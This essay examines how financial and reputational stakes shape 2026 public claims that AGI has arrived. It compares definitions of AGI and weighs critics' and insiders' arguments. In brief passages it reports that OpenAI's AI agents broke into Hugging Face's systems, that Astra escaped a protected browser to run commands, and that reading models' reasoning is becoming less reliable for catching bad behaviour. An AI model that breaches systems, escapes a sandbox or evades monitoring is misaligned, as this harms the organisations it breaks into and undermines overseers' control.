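# How Incentives Shape Public Claims That AGI Has Arrived

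## What "AGI" means in these claims, and how a stake can change a claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In 2026, well-informed people gave opposite answers about whether the same AI models had reached it. The sharpest split came in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, each said that AGI was here, and neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian magazine Information Age that Astra would surely fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Forrester, a firm that sells research and advice on technology, gave a third answer in a post titled *AGI Has Arrived, But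 It's Just Barely Competent*.

An arrival claim is a public statement that AGI already exists. A stake is anything the speaker gains or loses if people believe the claim, such as money, a contract right, a job or a reputation. Most people in this dispute have a stake, but that does not make any of them wrong. Part of the disagreement arose because the speakers were answering different questions, regardless of their stakes.

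### Four definitions that measure different things

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No exam can settle whether a system meets that definition. Someone would have to list the kinds of work, decide how much each one counts, and find out whether machines do most of it better than people, which depends more on labour statistics than on test scores. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that deciding what counts as economically valuable work is itself a value judgement. The definition doesn't exclude manual work, so people could still dispute whether a system that did every desk job was AGI. heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight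 on AGI than the Charter did.

In their 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. It rates performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the upper performance levels: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below these is "Emerging", for a system equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a Virtuoso at one game, so it counts as narrow AI. Morris's team rated the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available at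 the time as Emerging AGI.

A system's rating depends heavily on which tasks go into the grid. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* points out that the DeepMind proposal doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them would make a system general, or how to measure the humans in the comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by DeepMind researchers, fills some of these gaps. As the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn describes it in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), the new scheme covers ten mental faculties and requires an AI to match, on all ten, the median person in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That group is easier to match than the one used for the 2023 "Competent" level, which was the median of adults skilled at the task, but requiring a match on all ten faculties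 is stricter than requiring one on most tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which has 33 authors, is the one proposal that produces a number. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It takes its list of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built over about a century by looking at which test scores rise and fall together. Testers give the AI the sort of tasks that psychologists give people and award up to 10 points for each ability. An AI that totals 100% counts as AGI.

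| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
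| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

So GPT-5 was not AGI by this definition. The table shows that it got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information from recent experience. These are still the newest official scores, since the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only the same two models in August 2026. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They have published no score for Astra, so it is unclear whether their prediction holds for it. They invite other people to grade systems themselves, so anyone who now says Astra passes or fails this definition is relying on an unofficial score.

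The total also depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among several, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one area should not fully make up for a gap in another, because a person with one extreme deficit usually functions badly overall. It proposes a family of averages, calculated by raising each of the ten scores to a power p, taking the mean, then raising the result to the power 1/p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters, which for GPT-5 is zero. Averaging over values of p from −1 to 1 gives GPT-5 24% instead of 57%, using the same test results.

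In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a former Google engineer, argues against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a system's skill at any given task with enough training data. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of how well the system handles something new. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience. ARC Prize, the organisation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its current test, ARC-AGI-3, gives players unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and counts the moves they need.

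ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the more favourable of two test set-ups, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. By November 2026, ARC Prize was listing scores between 97% and 100% for the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yet it declined to call Astra AGI, reasoning that the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and that "any skill a human can" acquire covers much more. So far, these scores support a claim of AGI only for readers who treat the test as the definition.

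These approaches measure different things, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out about the DeepMind, 33-author and Chollet definitions. The paper also tested a typical arrival claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only where task performance was the measure. It failed on the 33-author and Chollet definitions, and it could not be judged on the economic definition without data on how far AI had replaced labour. One author did all the scoring, so the exact results deserve some caution. Still, people with nothing to gain could disagree this much about AGI, and any account of how stakes affect claims has to start from that disagreement.

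### Who has a stake, and when it becomes a conflict of interest

Most public claims about whether AGI has arrived come from engineers and researchers, executives, and analysts. Engineers and researchers can gain or lose money on shares in an AI firm, funding, jobs, and a public reputation for being right about AI. Executives who claim that AGI has arrived can gain investors, customers and a higher share price, but they may also lose a contract right or attract regulators' attention. Analysts sell their judgements, so they can win clients with a bold and timely verdict or lose them with a foolish one.

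Not every stake is a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) uses a definition from the ethicists Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when they are in a position where others rely on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than it would normally be. The interest can be money, loyalty or emotion. The person doesn't have to give in to it, so a judge whose sister is the defendant has a conflict of interest even if the trial is fair.

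In arrival claims, it matters whether people are relying on the speaker's judgement. When Huang praises what runs on Nvidia's chips, listeners can recognise that he is selling something and adjust for it. But people come to an analyst advising a client, or a professor explaining AI to a newspaper, for a judgement made on their behalf. Executives take on the same role whenever the public treats them as experts on the state of the technology, which in AI is most of the time.

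In research, the same people often hold both roles. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language technology published between 2000 and 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share rose to more than a third in 2024. They define any such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they did not test whether these papers reached different conclusions from the rest, so the figure measures only how common such conflicts are.

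### Five ways a stake can alter a claim

The crudest way a stake can change a claim is by leading people to say what they don't believe. Kahn thinks Huang did something like this. In March 2026 Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and later in the same conversation put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Kahn concludes that Huang knew AI still fell short, but the inference is weak. Huang's first answer was to a question about whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and he added that the company need not stay that valuable. Someone can sincerely believe that AI could do that but could not build Nvidia, which was worth more than $4 trillion. Showing that a speaker is insincere generally requires evidence of what the speaker thinks in private, which outsiders seldom have.

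A speaker can make a claim about AGI without lying by choosing a definition that makes it true. Microsoft's 2023 contract with OpenAI reportedly defined AGI by a threshold of $100 billion in profits. In March of that year, when OpenAI was nowhere near such profits, Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on GPT-4. Kahn interprets this as Microsoft ignoring its own financial definition when its marketing called for a different one. It may equally be that the company's lawyers and researchers never discussed the definition with each other.

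Sceptics can also switch standards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus co-wrote the 2025 definition with 32 others, but Forrester complains that he answered Huang in September with a harder list of ten tasks from a bet. Forrester used its own criteria to grade Astra, and they set a low bar. Its "competent AGI" need only work within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas DeepMind's "Competent" level covers most tasks. However, Forrester published its criteria 13 months before Astra came out, so it cannot have fitted them to the result. As Aguilera Briones observes, a definition isn't false because its author profits from it, though it is less fit to serve as everyone's standard.

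Someone with a stake in a claim can make it look stronger by choosing which evidence to present, even when everyone agrees on the definition. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI gave the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9%. ARC Prize, which ran the test, reports both that score and a score of 62.7%. They differ because of the harness, the software around a model during a test. The higher score came with a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compressed long histories. ARC Prize got the lower score with the plain harness it uses to compare all firms' models, where Astra had only the notes it chose to keep. Both scores are genuine, and the higher one fairly represents what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. But a reader who saw only the launch post would not know about the lower one.

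A stake can also change a claim through motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely come to believe what suits them. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) lists Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, among those who have speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Amodei noted that the coding abilities of Claude, Anthropic's model, are comparable to those of the company's top engineers. People at an AI firm watch a model code every day. They may give this ability great weight because it is impressive or because they welcome the conclusion, and they may not be able to tell which. Nothing suggests that Amodei in particular reasoned this way. Testing a speaker's honesty wouldn't reveal motivated reasoning, because the speaker believes the claim. Motivated reasoning can also lead a programmer to doubt that a machine has caught up because they would rather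 not believe it.

The last way is selection, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Kahn recounts that AGI has been OpenAI's stated mission since 2015, and that DeepMind's founders put the phrase on the front page of their first business plan in 2010. People who think AGI is impossible or centuries away have little reason to apply to such a company and some reason to leave it. After a decade of this, the staff will probably be more inclined than other computer scientists to see AGI in a new model, even if they all formed their opinions honestly and before being hired. Selection also affects the public debate about whether AGI has arrived. Kahn notes that some computer scientists avoid the term because they think nobody can define or measure it, so they are mostly missing from that debate.

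## The view that arrival claims are sales talk

In September 2026 Huang wrote that AGI had arrived and mentioned in the same post that Astra had trained on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells, as Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), a blog post by AkitaOnRails, reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and it likens Huang to someone selling shovels to gold miners. Fortune (2025) had already reported in March 2025, before Astra, that many researchers saw company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as "marketing spin".

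People who hold this view usually argue that the term "AGI" is too vague for claims of its arrival to be true or false, and that companies profit from the vagueness. They don't have to think that executives are lying. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they agree on what the term means because everyone uses it, in research papers and marketing alike.

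At the press briefing for Astra, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI is now a marketing term. It could also have been a frank answer about a word nobody has managed to define, though Brockman still closed the briefing by welcoming everyone to "the AGI era".

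### Marcus on definitions and incentives

Marcus has objected for years to companies settling a scientific question by announcement. In 2023, Microsoft's researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete AGI. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus called their paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked why a calculator wouldn't also count if nobody has to define "early" and "incomplete".

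His fuller argument came in a reply to Chen and colleagues, four academics who had claimed in Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus begin with the term's earlier meaning. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and later work by Ben Goertzel that stressed open-ended learning. They argue that people then weakened the standard. Some redefined AGI as good performance across many benchmarks, "often in parallel with growing commercial and strategic incentives". Others redefined it as the ability to do a large share of paid work. They say that the original standard remains unmet and that the claim that AGI has arrived depends on these weaker definitions.

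"In parallel" is a claim about timing, but no dates are given to support it, and the dates that are easy to check don't fit it very well. OpenAI adopted its economic definition in 2018, the year before it set up a for-profit arm and took its first investment from Microsoft. Some people have also raised the standard for AGI rather than lowered it. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist Musser quotes the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who says that many people now use "AGI" for what he would call superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived when machines began to have language, and he said so in print in 2023. He works for a company with a large stake in AGI, but Musser also reports that current systems pass some of the older definitions and fail others. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies diluted a single original standard. The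 remark about commercial incentives also seems out of place in a reply to four academics.

The other half of the reply is stronger. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from a good score alone which process produced it. Their example is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The reply predates Astra, and its list of things AI cannot do describes weaker models, but the point about inferring a general ability from particular successes doesn't depend on that list.

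By September Marcus was giving the technology more credit. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but denied that its success on ARC-AGI proved AGI. He also complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not, which he called "a sound marketing strategy" that often misleads. This is a better charge than a general one about incentives, because it identifies a company practice that changes what the public hears first, and outsiders can check it. The evidence here is mixed. ARC Prize, which had early results, published the lower of Astra's two scores on launch day, so at least one group did not simply repeat the company's message. Marcus also has an incentive to protect his reputation as a sceptic.

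### An argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, examines what purpose talk of AGI serves rather than whether any particular claim is true. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that AGI is so abstract that nobody can estimate its cost, and so absolute that nothing can outweigh it. Once people accept that a machine will soon solve the world's hardest problems, any objection to building it looks petty.

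Its main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who played down AI's harm to the climate. He argued that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway, so society should build the data centres and let AGI try. This argument turns a harm caused by AI into a reason to build more of it. AI Now points out that earlier enthusiasts for technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work, whereas this argument requires no explanation because it leaves AGI to find the solution.

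According to AI Now, the same promise keeps money flowing into computing power. The companies that already control most of it benefit from both the investment and the belief that whoever has the most will reach AGI first. People who know a particular field lose influence. A nurse may have views on how a hospital should use AI, but if AGI is about to transform medicine, the nurse is treated as someone the change will happen to. AI Now makes the same charge against people who warn that AGI could destroy humanity, because they also help sell the systems by describing them as immensely powerful.

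The Schmidt example is a single case of the argument being used, and it doesn't show how often officials or investors find it persuasive. AI Now doesn't compare spending decisions made with and without talk of AGI, and a government might fund data centres because it wants jobs or fears China. The argument also fits arrival claims poorly, because AI Now was writing in 2025 about an AGI that was always about to arrive. That promise was persuasive largely because nobody can inspect a machine that doesn't exist. An executive who says that AGI is here invites people to ask why it hasn't produced the promised cures.

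### What close reading finds in company leaders' texts

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which attaches to a product and fades within a few years when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and the excitement can continue for decades. Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in statements by AI leaders. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that each uncertainty leaves room for a story that attracts investment.

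The quotations in the paper show how much AI leaders leave open, but its explanation is weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting forecasts of AGI's arrival "often reflect funding cycles", but never compares the forecasts with the funding rounds. The forecasts also come from different people and concern different things, so they can vary without anyone having changed their mind. In 2011, Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Altman said in 2024 that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke in 2025 of AGI beginning in 2030.

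The theory is also so broad that it's hard to think of anything an AI executive could say about the future that would not count as deep hype. Promises of abundance count, and so do warnings of extinction. Belsunces Gonçalves assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, so the paper offers no argument against someone who thinks it has arrived. The paper describes AGI as "perpetually positioned as just beyond reach", but Huang and Brockman stopped positioning it that way in 2026. A defender of the theory could reply that the promise then moves to something further off. Hanna and Bender quote Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, saying in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but that the goal was the superintelligence after it.

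Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, is narrower and more careful. It compares two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which runs to about a thousand words, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times as long, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Barkett finds four moves in both:

- The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets, and goes on to predict that AI could double the human lifespan.
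- AGI appears as the next step in history, rather than as something that particular companies chose to build. Altman compresses decades of research and spending into "deep learning worked".
- The writer admits a risk and the optimism carries on undisturbed. Altman grants that jobs will change, then observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- The writer's company becomes necessary to the good future without any mention of its revenue or competitors. Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay.

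Barkett argues that two rivals with every reason to sound different ended up sounding alike because they occupy the same position, whatever their personalities. Barkett doesn't accuse Amodei of bad faith, and considers the view that such essays are signals to investors "not wrong" but incomplete. In Barkett's view, the essays also present the head of an AI company as the natural person to say what AI means for humanity, which helps create the authority that their writers then exercise. An executive could do this sincerely, without thinking about the share price.

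The essays are public, so anyone can read Altman's line about lamplighters and judge whether it answers the worry about jobs. Close reading can also reveal what a text leaves out, which surveys and share prices can't do. But it can't show what Altman believed while writing, and Barkett says it doesn't show whether readers were persuaded. With two essays and no comparison group, it also can't show that the four moves are peculiar to people selling AI. A cancer researcher writing hopefully about gene therapy, or a campaigner for nuclear power, might well use all of them. Barkett also allows that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. Finally, both essays are about the future, so neither is an arrival claim.

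### Patterns inside simple models

If good behaviour can mislead, researchers can look inside the model instead. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this with Meta's language model Llama 2 and found that its internal activity encoded where places are and when events happened. Some readers took such findings as a sign that language models understand the world. Patrick Altmeyer, Andrew Demetriou and colleagues responded in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) by looking for similar patterns in models that nobody would call intelligent.

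Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple statistical model used to predict some fact about the world from the numbers inside another model. They tried it on an untrained neural network with random weights, and the probe could still recover the coordinates of places, because the network had scrambled the information in its inputs without destroying it. They also applied principal component analysis, a technique more than a century old for summarising data, to interest rates on US government debt, and it produced quantities that economists recognise, such as the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Finally, they probed a language model trained on statements from the US central bank. The probe could predict inflation from the model's activity, but it also responded to sentences about growing and shrinking numbers of birds.

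So finding a meaningful pattern inside a model is weak evidence of understanding, let alone of AGI. Altmeyer and his co-authors drew on social science to explain why people read too much into such findings: humans look for patterns, favour evidence that fits what they expect, and attribute minds to things that behave a little like people. The paper is awkward support for the view that arrival claims are sales talk, because these habits could lead even a scientist with no financial stake to see AGI where there is none. It is also now mainly of historical interest, since people who say that AGI has arrived in 2026 generally point to what Astra can do, which the experiment doesn't address.

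### Two earlier announcements and who paid for them

Critics of AI hype often cite two older episodes, both more complicated than the usual account. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early learning machine, at a press event in Washington. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded the work. The New York Times printed a wire story saying that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". At the event, reporters saw a large IBM computer learn to tell left from right after 50 attempts.

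People often attribute those words to Rosenblatt, but they are a reporter's summary of what the Navy expected. According to the same story, Rosenblatt himself said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does. He later complained about how the press had handled the announcement. If the reporter summarized the Navy's expectations correctly, the boldest prediction came from the customer, which is unusual for sales talk. The Navy may have wanted to show that it was spending its money well.

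In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded both Shakey and Minsky's laboratory. Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him, and nobody has produced a recording. A safer quotation comes from Minsky's 1967 book, *Computation*, which was also wrong, though by less, in predicting that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

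Both men depended on military money and both were far too optimistic, at least about timing, but it is unclear whether the money caused the optimism. Minsky's funders had direct access to his laboratory and didn't have to rely on Life for news of its progress. Critics also tend to remember these forecasts because they failed. AI Now adds the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s seeking broad advances in AI. AI Now calls the initiative a failure and notes that it relied, as companies do now, on more computing power and data. But the comparison also lends some support to the companies' approach, since more computing power and data did eventually produce the models that people are now arguing about.

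### A motive does not make a claim false

The main objection to this view is that Huang would gain from people believing that AGI had arrived whether or not it had, so the gain can't settle whether it has. Someone who rejects an arrival claim because of who made it has learned nothing about Astra. Drug companies also profit from saying that their vaccines work, and many of the vaccines do work.

The best reply is to accept this and make a smaller claim. If Huang would have announced AGI whether or not it had arrived, his announcement is no evidence that it has, and listeners should look at the model instead. His answer to Fridman gives this some support, since it came six months before the release of the model he later credited with achieving AGI. He may have meant something different by AGI each time, but he didn't say so.

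This reply works less well against people who earlier held back from making the same claim. AI companies also needed investors in 2024, but Altman and Amodei wrote that autumn about a transformation still to come. If wanting to sell were enough to produce an arrival claim, they could have made one then.

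## The view that insiders believe what they say and know more

OpenAI's leaders may have waited until 2026 to say that AGI had arrived because they didn't believe it before then. People who build a model use it for months before anyone else can. Some of them were thinking about AGI long before it could make them rich, and a few have said or done things that look bad for business. On this view, an insider's claim that AGI has arrived is more a report of what they have seen than an attempt to sell something.

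### What insiders see first

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, outsiders began arguing about what its model, GPT-3.5, could do. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 in about August, Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published the day after Astra's launch. By the time ChatGPT launched, the staff noticed only GPT-3.5's flaws and couldn't imagine anyone wanting to use it. The public didn't get GPT-4 until March 2023, so for about half a year OpenAI's employees knew something important about the state of AI that no critic could have known.

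Sometimes the lead is longer. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, dates his confidence in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to results OpenAI obtained in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that within a week of Astra's launch, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

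In these cases insiders did know more, and outsiders later got a model, a report or a proof to examine. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model without ever publicly naming it, so outsiders will probably never test that one. Early access also gives insiders little idea of what will happen once a model is released. Brockman admits that he didn't expect people to love GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before it became a sensation.

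The argument from private knowledge is weaker for Astra itself, because OpenAI put the model on sale and outsiders could try it. OpenAI could also have put any private evidence that Astra was AGI into the launch materials. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that those materials omitted GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, although OpenAI defines AGI by such work. Outsiders therefore lack the figure they would most want to see, though the omission doesn't mean that Astra did badly.

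### Brockman's reasons

Brockman told Stratechery that he read Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence when he was first learning to program. Turing proposed a "child machine" that people would teach with rewards and punishments, since nobody could write down all the rules. This idea struck Brockman more than the paper's famous test of whether people can tell a machine from a human in conversation. At Harvard he asked to do AI research, looked at the language software of the day and decided it would never lead to AGI. Deep learning changed his mind in the early 2010s. He ran a reading group on the future of AI at the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer, and left in 2015 to help found OpenAI as a non-profit.

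If this account is right, he didn't take up AGI for the money, and he was capable of judging an AI system hopeless. But he gave the account himself while promoting a product. He could also have believed for years that AGI is possible and still be wrong that it has arrived, and someone who has spent a decade working toward a goal has a stake in having reached it even if no money is involved.

Brockman's case for an "AGI era" was fairly modest. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that hadn't happened. People have their own thresholds, and he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most of them. His own standard is whether a system behaves as one would expect of a real AI, by learning from people and adapting to their needs. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning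 after training, he replied that whether memories are stored in the model or in notes it writes for itself was a detail.

This disagreement about AGI is substantive and doesn't depend on anyone's stake. Someone who accepts notes as memory will be less troubled by GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. Brockman also said that the founders had wanted an AI that could use a screen, keyboard and mouse like a person since November 2015, and that Astra had finally crossed his threshold for this. If he remembers correctly, he was applying a standard he held long before he had Astra to sell. But he offered no evidence, such as a survey, of where "most people's" threshold lies.

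### What the Astra delay cost OpenAI

Because talk is cheap, people who study negotiations between states look for costly signals. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined these in 2023 as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if they don't follow through. It applied four kinds to AI:

- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
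- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start and never recovered.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, as with a promise of continued inspections.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) found in experiments that all four mechanisms could make a sender more credible when costs were high, but that only reducible costs could when costs were low. A signal must also cost more than a liar would gain from it. If being believed is worth $1 billion to an insincere company, it will spend $100 million to look sincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises this problem for governments that promise not to misuse powerful AI, since one with bad intentions could keep its promise until it had the power to break it.

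OpenAI's slowing of Astra is the best-known recent candidate for a costly signal from an AI company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet new security rules. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to its latest models' reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

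OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a sum. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Outsiders can't tell how late Astra was because they have no planned release date to compare with. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt existing sales. A blog post by the software developer Simon Willison quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% in the quarter so far, to more than $40 billion (Willison, 2026). That is about $1.5 billion a fortnight, and customers kept paying for the older models. OpenAI gave up some research time and whatever extra Astra would have earned by arriving sooner.

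OpenAI also had a practical reason to pause, since a second break-in could have done it far more harm than losing two weeks of training. The pause is therefore decent evidence that the company thought the danger was real, though not that it was acting out of virtue.

The announcements also advertised the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the delay and reported that Astra had scored 100% on a hacking benchmark and had broken out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, had described this kind of message in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". But OpenAI also made the product less appealing to paying customers by limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warning ordinary customers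 that safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI delayed Astra because it thought the model might be dangerously good at hacking. However much the delay cost, it is evidence only of that belief, and a model can be dangerously good at hacking without having broad human-level abilities.

### Pachocki's call for caution

On 6 September, the day Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. He also admitted that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI had launched a product three days earlier, and few companies publish such warnings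 about their products so soon after a launch.

Pachocki held this position before launch week. In July he had signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). But he doesn't seem to have risked much by repeating it, since Altman shared the essay and called it important. The essay also didn't commit OpenAI to much. Pachocki wrote that the company would hold back further scaling "as needed", without saying what would trigger this. He also wrote that it was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. On the same day, OpenAI advertised its progress in a second post, reporting that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist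 says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

An industry-wide slowdown would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so calling for one is less of a sacrifice than slowing down alone. Supporting binding rules would better test whether insiders believe what they say. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants mandatory safety standards, perhaps enforced by outside auditors. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told his followers that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If Bores is right, OpenAI was resisting a version of what Pachocki was asking for.

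Public promises don't always hold either. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic reasoned that pausing while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe. That may be true, but the change also shows that a company can withdraw a promise with few consequences.

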